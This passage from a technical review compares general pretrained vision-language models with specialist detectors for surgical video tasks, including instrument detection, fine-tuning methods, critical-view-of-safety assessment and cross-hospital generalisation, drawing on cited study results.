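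Gemma never found the microdebrider, the aspirating dissector or the through-cutting forceps, which together had 255 training frames and 542 test frames. Exact match counts a frame as wrong if even one instrument is missed, so these three could explain errors in up to 17% of the test frames. But Gemma got 49% of frames wrong, so most of its errors must have another cause.

Suction, the most common instrument, caused more errors than those three together. Gemma predicted it in 4,604 frames where it was absent and missed it in 1,233 where it was present, so suction errors alone made 29% of the test frames wrong. YOLO's precision and recall imply that it made these kinds of errors in about 21% of frames. Some of the false positives may be frames that show the aspirating dissector or the microdebrider, which also remove fluid or tissue by suction.

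Gemma also missed some instruments that were not especially rare. It found the surgical knife in only 5% of the frames that contained it, while YOLO found it in 90%. Yet the two models had almost the same ROC-AUC for the knife, 0.94 for Gemma and 0.95 for YOLO. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random frame with the instrument than to a random frame without it. Gemma's scores therefore separated frames with and without the knife well, but its probability for the knife rarely passed the 50% cut-off for counting it as present, whereas YOLO's cut-off was 25%.

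In this comparison, Gemma had a higher ROC-AUC than YOLO on 8 of the 15 instruments, but YOLO had a higher F1 on all 15. The text version of Gemma, which needs no cut-off, found scissors in 53% of the frames that contained them, while the classification version found them in 14%. Using some of the training operations to choose a separate cut-off for each instrument might therefore have narrowed YOLO's lead in F1.

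A better cut-off would probably not help Gemma much with the grasper. The model had thousands of training examples of this tool, but its ROC-AUC was only 0.71, compared with 0.84 for YOLO.

### Boxes give more information than lists

For a frame with a drill and a suction tube, Gemma's label was only "drill, suction", so Gemma had to learn from many frames which shape went with which name. YOLO's label also gave each instrument's position, so YOLO could learn which pixels belonged to the drill.

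Skobelev and colleagues recognised that this might be unfair, so they trained ResNet-50 on the same lists as Gemma. ResNet-50 is a small, fairly old image network with 23.6 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet photographs. It reached 39.6%, which they note is better than every general model scored without further training.

However, that comparison mostly shows the value of labels, since ResNet-50 had learned from 47,618 labelled frames and the general models from none. Gemma, a large general model, beat ResNet-50 by 11.5 points after training on the same lists.

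ResNet-50 scored 15 points below YOLO. The researchers take this as a sign that bounding boxes help, though the two networks also differ in design, pretraining and length of training. Both scored about 70% on an easier measure, whether the model's most confident prediction is an instrument present in the frame, so YOLO's advantage was in naming every instrument.

A series of public competitions also suggests that bounding boxes matter. *Intuitive Surgical SurgToolLoc and SurgVU Challenges Results* (Zia, Berniker and colleagues, 2023, since updated to cover the years up to 2025) reports on competitions in which teams located instruments in videos of robotic surgery training. The organisers supplied automatic records of which tools were attached to the robot, but at first no boxes. Teams that made their own boxes, by hand or with tracking software, consistently beat those that relied on the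 records alone. The best mean average precision rose from 0.42 in 2024 to 0.52 in 2025, when the organisers added a small set of frames with boxes. Because these competitions scored the position of the instruments, boxes would help more than in a test that scores only names.

No experiment trained both Gemma and YOLO on boxes, or both on lists, so YOLO's 3.7-point lead can't be attributed to its being a specialist.

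### Gemma wins on gallbladder surgery

Skobelev and colleagues repeated the comparison on CholecT50, a public dataset of gallbladder surgery videos covering six instruments, using 40 videos for training and 10 for testing. Gemma with a rank of 128 reached 83.02% exact match and YOLO reached 81.37%. Gemma had the higher F1 on the hook, clipper, grasper and scissors, while YOLO did better on the irrigator and bipolar forceps. Gemma had higher precision on all six instruments, but YOLO detected a larger share of the true cases for five of them.

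Larger adapters also had a different effect, raising accuracy on new videos at every step, from 64.7% at rank 2 to 85.1% at rank 1,024. Accuracy on the training frames rose from 67.1% to 95.9%, so the gap at the highest rank was about 11 points, compared with 59 points in neurosurgery. The best version of Gemma beat YOLO by 3.7 points, the same margin by which YOLO had won on the neurosurgical videos.

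YOLO may have had a disadvantage. CAMMA, which created CholecT50, provides bounding boxes for only five of the dataset's 50 videos. YOLO therefore either trained on far fewer videos than Gemma or used boxes from another source, which might have been less accurate.

The two datasets differ in several ways that could explain why Gemma did so much better on gallbladder surgery. The gallbladder dataset has six instruments and the neurosurgical one has 31. Surgeons use the grasper and hook in nearly every gallbladder removal, so the training and test videos contain a similar mix, while in neurosurgery some instruments appear almost only in the test operations. All the gallbladder videos come from Strasbourg, whereas the neurosurgical ones come from seven institutions. The experiments can't separate the effect of the number of instruments from the effect of the variety of hospitals and operations.

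The claim that small specialists beat large general models is therefore too strong. Each won once, and the general model won the only comparison with matching labels. Still, a model a thousandth the size can come within a few points of a large one, which is a good reason to try a specialist first for a fixed list of instruments. More trainable weights helped on the uniform gallbladder videos but helped little on the varied neurosurgical ones, where labels from more operations, especially those with rare instruments, would probably help more.

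### Locating instruments in robotic surgery

*Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (Poudel, Simon and Linte, January 2026) compared models that had all been trained on bounding boxes. The data came from videos of 13 robotic prostate removals, with 2,324 frames for training and 1,125 frames from five separate operations for testing. The models had to name seven kinds of instrument and draw a box around each one.

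The study adapted three general models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, with LoRA at rank 8. It compared them with Grounding DINO, a detector pretrained on everyday images to find objects named in a text prompt. Fine-tuning turned this detector into a surgical specialist, much as it did with YOLO.

The general models gave no confidence scores, so the researchers counted different types of error instead of calculating mean average precision. They considered a box well placed if the area it shared with the true box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered.

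| Type of error, among 2,861 instruments | Qwen2.5 before | Qwen2.5 after | Grounding DINO before | Grounding DINO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument missed | 1,170 | 329 | 1,365 | 351 |
| Right place, wrong name | 1,313 | 249 | 1,516 | 299 |
| Right name, badly placed box | 229 | 140 | 171 | 56 |
| Wrong name and badly placed box | 471 | 81 | 673 | 17 |
| Box where there is no instrument | 337 | 133 | 272 | 49 |
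| Second box on the same instrument | 0 | 0 | 2 | 79 |

After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 performed roughly as well as Grounding DINO. Qwen2.5 was better at naming the instruments and missed slightly fewer, while Grounding DINO drew better boxes and raised fewer false alarms. Qwen2.5 made 932 errors in total and Grounding DINO made 851, though one mistake can count as two types of error. The small differences in the table don't mean much, because Grounding DINO reports only boxes above a confidence cut-off, and changing the cut-off would reduce either missed instruments or false alarms while increasing the other.

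Poudel and colleagues suggest that Grounding DINO locates objects well because it was trained as a detector, while Qwen2.5 learned more names from its large collection of images and text. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly.

The other general models did much worse. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA reported all seven instruments in every image, and InternVL missed 2,623 of the 2,861 instruments. After fine-tuning, both named instruments well, each misnaming only 54 that it had located correctly, but LLaVA put 1,468 boxes in the wrong place and InternVL put 1,576. A hospital that had tried only LLaVA might have concluded that general models can't do this task.

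### LoRA or full fine-tuning?

Most of the evidence suggests that LoRA is at least as accurate as full fine-tuning, even though it trains far fewer weights. However, few studies have compared the two directly on surgical video.

In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of SAM3 for Prompt-Driven Surgical Concept Segmentation* (July 2026), Liu, Huang and colleagues adapted SAM 3, a general model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, such as "grasper". They trained one adapter on frames of gallbladder, kidney and cataract surgery. It changes the parts of SAM 3 that interpret the prompt, find the object and track it, but not the image encoder. The trainable weights number 8.3 million, or 0.98% of the total. Training needs 9 GB of memory, compared with about 80 GB for full fine-tuning, so it can run on a single consumer graphics card.

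The gains over plain SAM 3 were large. In one gallbladder clip, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines rose from 30.3% to 90.5% for the grasper. In another, it rose from 1.2% to 83.5% for fat and from 63.2% to 94.5% for the hook. SAM 3 already outlined the liver well, and the score there rose from 92.5% to 97.3% in one clip.

These results probably overstate performance. The four gallbladder test clips come from only two operations, and other clips of the same operations appear to have been available for training. For kidney surgery, the listed classes score between 39% and 74%, but the overall average is 26.9%, so the unlisted classes must have scored much lower.

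Liu and colleagues also report beating full fine-tuning, but the fully fine-tuned model they used was Medical SAM3, which other researchers had trained on 33 medical datasets. It did worse than plain SAM 3 on most of the gallbladder structures. The comparison shows that training on the target operations matters more than general medical training. It doesn't show whether LoRA is better than full fine-tuning, because nobody had fully fine-tuned SAM 3 on the same surgical frames. The study also didn't include a small specialist such as YOLO.

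Fairer comparisons of the two methods exist outside surgery. In *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?*, Kazakov, Javat and Cakir (2026) trained SAM 3 with both methods on five datasets, and LoRA at rank 8 did better on four. Raising the rank further didn't reliably help, and on colon scans even rank 1 was competitive. *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) tested small added modules, a method closely related to LoRA, on brain tumours and found a similar advantage.

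For surgical video, the best comparison is on cataract surgery. In *Watch and Learn*, Gastager, Ghazaei and Patsch (2025) started with a general video-language model of 239 million weights and trained it on about 150,000 clips of narrated cataract surgery from YouTube. They then fine-tuned it on phase labels from the CATARACTS dataset, either fully or with rank-8 LoRA. They also tested both versions on another dataset, Cataract-101, without training on its labels.

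| Task | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning | LoRA or similar | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon, CT scans | Dice | 79.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | Kazakov and colleagues |
| Vessels, CT scans | Dice | 22.5 | 59.9 | 61.0 | Kazakov and colleagues |
| Multiple sclerosis, MRI scans | Dice | 18.1 | 86.1 | 86.9 | Kazakov and colleagues |
| Materials in photographs | Dice | 50.7 | 68.0 | 71.6 | Kazakov and colleagues |
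| Land use from above | Dice | 54.1 | 63.0 | 61.5 | Kazakov and colleagues |
| Brain tumours, MRI scans | Dice | 77.3 | 79.2 | 83.0 | *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3* |
| Cataract phases, same dataset | Accuracy | 85.7 | 88.2 | 88.9 | Gastager and colleagues |
| Cataract phases, unseen dataset | Accuracy | 19.8 | 33.0 | 47.4 | Gastager and colleagues |

In their three tests on scans, Kazakov and colleagues also gave the model a box drawn around the true target, which makes the task easier. All three versions in the row for the same cataract dataset had an extra network that had learned the order of phases from labels.

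The two cataract models differed by less than a point on the dataset they were trained on, but LoRA led by 14 points on the unseen dataset. Gastager and colleagues think full fine-tuning overwrote some of what the model had learned from the varied YouTube videos, while LoRA kept the original weights and added to them. LoRA's accuracy of 47.4% is still too low for clinical use, and the result comes from one model and one pair of datasets.

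LoRA doesn't always transfer better than full fine-tuning. When Kazakov and colleagues trained on aerial images of cities and tested on the countryside, LoRA lost less accuracy, but full fine-tuning still had the higher score. A hospital that expects its videos to differ from the training data would have to test both methods.

The cataract model also did well against specialists once it had labels from the target dataset. With an added network that models the order of phases, it reached 97.3% accuracy on Cataract-101, compared with 96.5% for the best earlier specialist, which had separate branches for the tools and the pupil. On the gallbladder videos of Cholec80, a version without the YouTube training reached 95.1%, compared with 92.5% for SKiT, a specialist. The added network uses the whole video, including later frames, while SKiT was built for live use, so the gallbladder result doesn't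 show which would be better during an operation.

Fine-tuning can also make a general model worse. In the 2025 competition that Zia and colleagues describe, a University of Manchester team used a variant of LoRA to fine-tune InternVL3 to answer questions about surgical video, with 8,845 questions and answers made from templates. On the team's own test questions, this raised the model's BLEU score, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches reference answers, from 0.57 to 0.85. On the organisers' hidden test, the fine-tuned model scored 0.24 and the original 0.28. The model had probably learned the style of the templates more than the content of the videos, although BLEU also penalises correct answers in unexpected words.

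## Can pretrained models judge the critical view of safety?

Without labelled examples, pretrained models judge the critical view of safety only slightly better than chance. After training on labelled examples, general pretrained models match or beat earlier specialist models on Endoscapes, the main public dataset for this task. Even then, they will often be wrong when they confirm the view before the surgeon cuts, and a wrong confirmation can contribute to an injury.

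### Why a second check could help

Bile duct injury occurs in roughly 0.3% to 0.7% of keyhole gallbladder removals (Toh, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *CasCVS-Net*), compared with 0.1% to 0.2% of open ones (*Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review). Most of these injuries happen because the surgeon mistakes one structure for another, rather than through a slip of the hand (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026, *When accuracy hides risk*). The main bile duct, for example, can look like the cystic duct.

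The critical view guards against this with three criteria, all of which the surgeon must meet before clipping anything:

- **Two structures:** two tubes, and only two, run into the gallbladder. These are the cystic duct and the cystic artery.
- **Cleared triangle:** no fat or fibrous tissue remains in the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the main duct from the liver and the liver's edge.
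- **Exposed plate:** the lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver bed, which exposes a surface called the cystic plate.

Papers number the criteria differently, so the names above are safer than "criterion 1".

*The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies reporting that surgeons could achieve the view in 90% to 95% of operations but often do so in only 10% to 15%. Surgeons also overestimate how often they succeed. At one Dutch hospital, surgeons' notes recorded the view in 80% of 1,108 operations, but reviewers who watched the videos often disagreed. Feedback seems to help. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* describes an earlier project in which surgeons used a video analysis program, and the share of operations in which they achieved the view rose from 39.2% to 69.2% within three months.

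### Why the judgement is hard

The criteria for the critical view of safety depend on small details. A few strands of fat can determine whether the hepatocystic triangle counts as clear, and a model can't confirm that only two structures enter the gallbladder without ruling out a third. The anatomy is also hard to find. In the Endoscapes test set, the cystic plate and the hepatocystic triangle each appear in only about 40% of frames. Published detectors reach a mean average precision of 8 to 19 on these two structures, compared with over 60 on the gallbladder and the instruments.

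Each frame needs three separate yes-or-no answers, so there are eight possible combinations. A model that picks one label from a list, as phase recognition models do, doesn't fit the task.

In *SwinCVS*, Nowak, Mazomenos and colleagues (2025) count 6,960 labelled training frames in Endoscapes, of which 72% meet none of the three criteria for the critical view of safety. Only 1,088 meet the two-structures criterion, 780 the cleared-triangle criterion and 1,245 the exposed-plate criterion. The training frames come from only 120 videos, so a model has far fewer independent examples than these counts suggest.

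Experts also disagree. The three surgeons who labelled Endoscapes had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.38, according to *Multi-modal Representations for Fine-grained Multi-label Critical View of Safety Recognition* (Baby, Srivastav and colleagues, 2025). The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) later ran a public competition with 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries, each showing the 90 seconds before the first clip. Three surgeons rated each video, from a pool of 20 who had all passed an exam requiring at least 75% agreement with expert ratings. Even so, Xiang and colleagues found that in 27% of the training videos that failed by majority vote, one of the three surgeons thought all the criteria were met, so another panel might have passed some of those videos.

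### How specialist models do it

Most specialist models first learn to find the anatomy. The earliest, DeepCVS, outlines the structures and then gives a classifier both the image and the outlines. LG-CVS turns the outlines into a graph, with a node for each structure and links that describe their relative positions, and classifies the graph. SV2LSTG does the same over ten frames. Performance depends heavily on the outlines. When Baby and colleagues removed the cystic duct from the outlines used to train a graph model, its score fell by 8 points.

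Experts need a lot of time to draw outlines, and only 493 Endoscapes frames have public ones. Nowak and colleagues therefore built SwinCVS to learn from the yes-or-no labels alone. They took SwinV2, a general image network pretrained on everyday photographs, and trained it on Endoscapes. A second network uses the features of five successive frames to predict the labels for the last one. SwinCVS reached a mean average precision of 67.5, against 64.7 for SV2LSTG in the same study.

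Much of this came from the choice of image network. On single frames, SwinV2 scored 64.5 and the older ResNet-50 scored 46.8, although both were pretrained on everyday photographs and then trained on the same labels.

SwinCVS scored lower than SV2LSTG on the two-structures criterion, with 65.0 against 68.7. Nowak and colleagues attribute this to the lack of outlines, since the duct and artery are small and often partly hidden. The weakness is important because this criterion is the most directly tied to cutting the wrong duct.

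By contrast, Toh and colleagues used all the available labels. CasCVS-Net first draws boxes around the structures, uses the boxes to guide the outlines, and then pools image features inside each outline to judge the criteria. It scored 67.2, compared with 47.9 for a similar network trained on the safety labels alone. When the researchers removed the link between the outlines and the final judgement, the score fell to 55.8. A version that learned all three tasks at once from scratch, instead of in sequence, scored only 28.0 because it never learned to find the structures.

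The highest published score in this group comes from a system made of general pretrained parts. Xu, Luo and Chen (2026), in *Structured Reasoning Agentic Framework for Interpretable Critical View of Safety Assessment*, call it ReasonCVS, and it works in three steps:

1. SAM 3, the general outlining model, finds the anatomy after fine-tuning with LoRA on the public outlines.
2. A general vision-language model, with no surgical training, answers detailed questions about each criterion and gives its confidence and reasons.
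3. Qwen-3 32B, a general language model fine-tuned with LoRA, weighs these answers and decides whether each criterion is met.

The dataset has no worked explanations, so Xu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the second step's answers and the correct labels, and had it write the reasoning connecting them. They then trained Qwen to reproduce that reasoning. The full system scored 68.1, compared with 60.3 without the fine-tuned language model and 43.6 without any of the three parts.

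The table also gives balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on frames that meet a criterion and its accuracy on frames that don't.

| Model on Endoscapes | Labels it learned from | Mean average precision | Balanced accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Safety labels | 51.5 | 66.7 | Xu and colleagues |
| DeepCVS | Safety labels, outlines | 60.5 | 73.5 | Xu and colleagues |
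| LG-CVS | Safety labels, outlines | 63.2 | 74.8 | Xu and colleagues |
| SV2LSTG | Safety labels, outlines | 64.3 | 73.4 | Xu and colleagues |
| CasCVS-Net | Safety labels, boxes, outlines | 67.2 | 74.7 | Toh and colleagues |
| SwinCVS | Safety labels | 67.5 | 70.3 | Nowak and colleagues |
| ReasonCVS | Safety labels, outlines | 68.1 | 81.4 | Xu and colleagues |

The top three are effectively tied on mean average precision. All the models were tested on the same 40 videos, and when Nowak and colleagues trained SwinV2 five times, its scores had a standard deviation of about two points. ReasonCVS's lead in balanced accuracy is larger. The ResNet-50 baseline also ranges from 46.8 to 51.5 across papers, so a gain of a few points over "ResNet-50" may reflect the baseline more than the new method.

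The SAGES competition is further evidence that general pretraining works well here once there are enough labels. The winner on accuracy, a Stanford team called Farm, adapted several general image networks, including DINOv2 and SigLIP, with LoRA and combined seven of the resulting models. It reached a mean average precision of 69.1, compared with 59.1 for the organisers' baseline, a descendant of LG-CVS. These scores can't be compared with those on Endoscapes because the videos are different. Four of the five most accurate teams used surgical datasets or pretraining on surgical footage, but their entries differed in too many other ways to show how much this helped.

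Alapatt and colleagues offer thin evidence for their suggestion that the top systems are approaching expert level. The "expert" used for comparison always sided with the minority when the three surgeons disagreed, so it is close to the worst rater the panel could contain. The top five teams beat it by about 23 points in macro F1, but a typical surgeon on the panel would do so too.

### Teaching the criteria to a lecture-trained model

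Lecture-trained models link surgical images with words, so in principle they could judge the criteria from written descriptions. Baby and colleagues first tried this without labels. On Endoscapes, SurgVLP scored 26.2, HecVL 28.5 and PeskaVLP 26.6. Baby and colleagues put random guessing at 19, but Nowak's frame counts suggest it is nearer 23 on the test set, which would make the models' small advantage even smaller.

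Their method, CVS-AdaptNet, fine-tunes such a model with paired sentences. For each criterion, GPT-4 wrote many versions of a positive sentence, such as "Seeing two structures cystic duct and cystic artery in the image", and of a negative one, such as "A general medical image not showing cystic duct or cystic artery". Training pairs each frame that meets the criterion with a random positive sentence and every other frame with a negative one. The model learns to bring each frame's embedding closer to those of the sentences that fit it.

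SurgVLP's loss would work badly here because it pushes a clip away from other clips' sentences even when they fit. If ten frames in a batch of 64 show a cleared triangle, the loss would push each of them away from nine sentences that correctly describe it. CVS-AdaptNet instead uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the model's matching probabilities with a target that counts every fitting sentence as correct.

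One way to get an answer from the trained model is to compare the frame with one positive and one negative sentence. If the similarities are s⁺ and s⁻, the probability that the criterion is met is

p = exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻))

With similarities of 0.6 and 0.4, p is 0.55. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so p falls between 0.12 and 0.88. This narrow range doesn't affect mean average precision, which depends only on the order of the frames, but a live system would need a carefully chosen cut-off.

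| Starting point | Training | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, everyday photographs | Labels only | 51.5 |
| ResNet-50, unlabelled surgical video | Labels only | 57.4 |
| PeskaVLP's image network | Labels only | 48.9 |
| General image network and clinical text network | Paired sentences | 50.3 |
| SurgVLP | Paired sentences | 51.4 |
| HecVL | Paired sentences | 51.7 |
| PeskaVLP | Paired sentences | 57.6 |

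CVS-AdaptNet with PeskaVLP beat the image-only baseline by 6 points. The sentences clearly helped PeskaVLP, whose image network scored only 48.9 without them, but they did little for SurgVLP or HecVL. The same ResNet-50 pretrained on surgical footage without any text did as well as CVS-AdaptNet with PeskaVLP.

The wording of the training sentences changed the score by several points. With PeskaVLP as the starting point, one fixed sentence per criterion gave 54.3, long anatomical descriptions gave 53.2, and varied sentences of medium detail gave 57.5. The model trained on fixed sentences overfitted to them and failed when Baby and colleagues worded the criteria differently. Networks without surgical pretraining reached 50.3 with the proper sentences, 49.3 with general surgical text and 45.1 with random text. Random text therefore lowered the score by about 5 points, and the rest of its difference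 from 57.5 comes from the weaker starting point.

Baby and colleagues compare CVS-AdaptNet with LG-CVS, which scores almost 10 points higher at 67.3. That version of LG-CVS probably learned from private outlines of all 201 videos, because other papers report 63.2 with the public outlines. Using the lower score would reduce the gap to 5.6 points. SwinCVS is a harder comparison because it scores 67.5 and, like CVS-AdaptNet, uses no outlines. CVS-AdaptNet's advantage is that it needs little compute, training in about four hours on one graphics card.

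### General multimodal models and the constant answer

General multimodal models did badly on safety criteria in tests by Rau and colleagues, and the newer models tested in SurgKnowBench did little better. SurgKnowBench's safety test has only 96 samples from Cholec80-CVS, in which Ríos and colleagues scored each criterion from 0 to 2.

InternVL2.5-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B each got 71.2% of the scores right, the same as the majority baseline. All three had a kappa of 0. Zhang and colleagues checked InternVL2.5-8B's answers and found that it kept giving the most common score for each criterion.

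As with the program that always answers "not met" on Endoscapes, a constant answer agrees with the surgeons exactly as often as chance would. Chance agreement is the program's rate of "not met" times the surgeons' rate, plus the same product for "met". If 29 of 100 frames meet a criterion and the program always says "not met", this comes to

(1.00 × 0.71) + (0.00 × 0.29) = 0.71

The program is also right on 71 of the 100 frames, so its kappa is 0. Any constant answer gets a kappa of 0, however common that answer is. It also gets 0 on the weighted kappa in SurgKnowBench, because its errors are exactly those expected by chance.

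| Program, on 100 frames of which 29 meet the criterion | Correct "met" | False "met" | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "not met" | 0 | 0 | 71% | 0 |
| Always says "met" | 29 | 71 | 29% | 0 |
| Says "met" for 50 frames | 25 | 25 | 71% | 0.42 |

The first and third programs in this made-up example have the same accuracy, but only the third has learned anything about the frames.

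GPT-4o-mini and Lingshu-32B, a medical model, made the opposite mistake, often marking criteria as achieved when the surgeons had given low scores. Their accuracies were 15.6% and 9.4%, well below the 32.8% from random guessing, and their kappas were also about 0. Qwen3-VL-32B had the best kappa of the 17 models, 0.08, but its accuracy was 31.6%, far below that of the three models that did no better than a constant answer.

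### Splitting each criterion into smaller checks

A model may do better if it doesn't have to answer the whole question at once. You, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Sum-of-Checks*, worked with surgeons to split each criterion into checks, such as whether liver tissue is visible through the triangle or whether an instrument blocks the view. A general model answers each check with a short reason, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score:

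score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ

Each r is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" or "uncertain". The surgeons set the weights w, which add up to 1. In one example from Claude Opus 4.5, the checks that passed for the cleared triangle had a combined weight of 0.6, above the cut-off of 0.5, so the method correctly marked the criterion as met. A surgeon can see which checks failed and dispute any of them.

You et al. tested whether a pretrained model could judge the critical view of safety in 791 Endoscapes frames. They asked the model directly, asked it to reason step by step, or had it write its own sub-questions, and tried each method with and without four labelled examples in the prompt.

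| Model | Asked directly, no examples | Best other prompting method | Sum-of-Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.7 | 33.1 | 36.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.9 | 29.8 | 34.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.9 | 32.9 | 37.0 |

Each model gained about 4 points of mean average precision over the best alternative. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the much larger Claude Opus added almost nothing. A score of 37.0 is still well below the 51.5 of a plain ResNet-50 trained on labels, though the ResNet-50 score covers the full test set.

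The checks did little without the examples. When You and colleagues removed the examples, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 36.9 to 30.5, lower than the 32.6 it got from step-by-step reasoning without examples. (Rau and colleagues found that examples in the prompt raised some surgical scores up to threefold.) The fixed weights also helped, since the score fell to 34.3 when the model combined the checks itself.

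Random examples weren't good enough, so the researchers picked clear cases with different combinations of met and unmet criteria, preferably pairs that looked alike but differed in one criterion. All the examples came from the same dataset as the test frames, so a hospital with different cameras would probably have to find its own.

The models answered checks about camera view and instrument position consistently, but their answers about anatomy varied much more. Breaking the question into separate checks therefore helps show where a model fails, which is mostly on the checks that matter for safety. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

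### A false "met" costs more than a false "not met"

Accuracy and mean average precision treat a false "met" and a false "not met" alike, but their consequences differ greatly. After a false "not met", the surgeon looks again or dissects a little further, which usually adds some time. A false "met" may lead a surgeon who has misread the anatomy to clip and cut the main bile duct. GPT-4o-mini's errors in SurgKnowBench were of this more dangerous kind. The same danger makes it sensible for Sum-of-Checks to count "uncertain" as "no".

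Suppose a false "met" is c times as harmful as a false "not met", and the program estimates a probability p that the view is adequate. Confirming the view has an expected harm of (1 − p) × c and withholding confirmation has an expected harm of p, so the program should confirm only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). If a false "met" is 20 times as harmful, p must be above 95%. A 50% cut-off makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

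Current models are a long way from this. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned the general image encoder DINOv3 on the 700 SAGES training videos, which raised its mean average precision from 43 to 57, still below the competition's best. They then set a cut-off so that the model would wrongly confirm about 10% of inadequate views, and ran it once on the 300 test videos. It confirmed 54 views, of which 29 were adequate. With 54% of confirmations correct, they would be worth making only if confirming an inadequate view were at most 1.2 times as harmful as failing to confirm an adequate one.

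The wrong confirmations were also more common among videos on which surgeons disagreed. The program wrongly confirmed 21% (8 of 39) of the inadequate videos that one of the three surgeons had passed, but only 9% of those that none had passed. In five of those eight videos, most of the surgeons had found that the two-structures criterion was not met. Xiang and colleagues explain that a video accepted by one surgeon in three probably looks adequate to many others, so a model that has learned surgeons' opinions well will give it a high score. A cut-off that allows a fixed share of errors then lets through the highest-scoring inadequate videos first.

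They prove that, under simplified assumptions about how panels form, a more accurate model makes more of these errors at the same overall error rate. In their data, the more accurate of the 11 model versions tended to make more of them, but the trend was statistically uncertain.

A stricter cut-off, which also limits errors on the disputed videos, reduced wrong confirmations on those videos from eight to two. But the program then confirmed only 10% of adequate views in time, down from 35%, and seven of its 15 confirmations were still wrong. Surgeons would get "not yet" in most operations where the view was fine, and might learn to ignore it.

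Results from operating rooms look much better. *The digital scalpel* (2026) describes a series of planned operations in which an AI system agreed with blinded experts on the view in every case. In another study, a system withheld confirmation every time inflammation or distorted anatomy had kept the surgeon from achieving the view. But almost all of this evidence comes from planned operations at single hospitals on gallbladders with little inflammation, whereas most injuries happen in inflamed, scarred ones. The SAGES videos have a similar gap because the organisers excluded operations in which the surgeon changed strategy after finding it unsafe to continue.

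## How much does the result depend on how the models are tested?

The choice of test affects how far specialist models lead general ones, and sometimes which is ahead. Specialists do best when the test videos come from the same dataset as their training videos, and they lose much of their lead on videos from other datasets. Many small differences between models may be due to chance, because a test with thousands of frames often covers only a dozen or so patients.

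### Testing specialists on unfamiliar videos

Most of the specialist scores in earlier sections come from tests on new patients from the dataset the model was trained on, usually with the same hospital, cameras and labellers. General models don't have this advantage. Rau and colleagues therefore looked for tasks with two suitable datasets, where scores were available for specialist models trained on one and tested on the other. They found four: instrument presence, phase recognition, the critical view of safety and drawing boxes around anatomy. They compared these out-of-domain scores with those of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and SurgVLP.

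The gap between the specialist and the general models shrank considerably. Without any labelled examples, GPT-4o beat the specialist on instrument presence, and SurgVLP almost matched it on the critical view of safety. With five labelled examples per class in the prompt, general models beat the specialist on instruments by up to 58% and nearly caught up on phases. The 58% is relative, so if the specialist's F1 were 0.40, the general model's would be about 0.63. The exception was anatomy, where general models drew poor boxes around organs and vessels, and examples didn't help.

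The comparison with examples favours the general models, because they received examples from the new dataset and the specialist received none. A hospital could also use those 35 labelled frames, five for each of seven phases, to adjust a specialist. GPT-4o had no such advantage when it won on instruments without any examples, but the datasets' different rules for when a tool counts as present may explain part of that win. Its training data may also have included some surgical images, as Rau and colleagues acknowledge.

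They conclude that neither kind of model is robust enough for general use in surgery. That seems right, since a general model can outperform a specialist model here simply because the specialist has become much worse.

### The same operation in two hospitals

The gastric bypass study by Lavanchy and colleagues gives a cleaner measure of this loss because it used the same definitions for videos from Strasbourg and Bern. The researchers trained a specialist model, MTMS-TCN, on 40 videos from one hospital and tested it on 20 from each. The model combines an image network pretrained on everyday photographs with a second network that follows the order of events using only past frames.

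| Training videos | Test videos | Phases, accuracy | Phases, F1 | Steps, accuracy | Steps, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | Strasbourg | 90.2 | 79.9 | 77.8 | 57.3 |
| Bern | Strasbourg | 64.4 | 33.1 | 44.9 | 23.8 |
| Both | Strasbourg | 90.2 | 81.9 | 78.0 | 58.4 |
| Bern | Bern | 85.3 | 62.4 | 67.5 | 48.0 |
| Strasbourg | Bern | 72.4 | 39.1 | 49.0 | 23.2 |
| Both | Bern | 85.6 | 60.6 | 67.7 | 46.8 |

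Moving to the other hospital lowered phase F1 by 47 points on the Strasbourg videos and 23 points on the Bern videos. Most differences between surgical and general encoders were a few points.

Lavanchy and colleagues suggest two causes. The instruments, lighting and patients look different in Bern and Strasbourg, and surgeons in Bern often omit phases that are routine in Strasbourg, so a model trained in Bern has few examples of them. On the Strasbourg videos, adding a network that follows the order of events raised the Bern-trained image network's F1 only from 32.7 to 33.1.

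Training on data from both hospitals restored the scores to about the level of a model trained only on data from the hospital being tested. This is encouraging for a hospital that can contribute labelled videos, but it doesn't show that such a model would work in a third hospital.

The specialist models' drop in score at another hospital also changes how they compare with models that use no labels. In its own paper, the lecture-trained PeskaVLP reached a phase F1 of 28.6 on the Strasbourg videos, 51 points behind the specialist trained in Strasbourg but less than 5 behind the one trained in Bern. On the Bern videos, PeskaVLP scored 22.6, about 16 points behind the specialist trained in Strasbourg. These gaps are approximate because the two studies differ in details like whether they include the phase "other".

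### Twenty thousand frames from thirteen patients

Skobelev and colleagues report that YOLO scored 54.73% on neurosurgical instruments (95% confidence interval 54.03% to 55.44%) and Gemma scored 51.08% (50.39% to 51.81%). These intervals look narrow enough to show which model is better.

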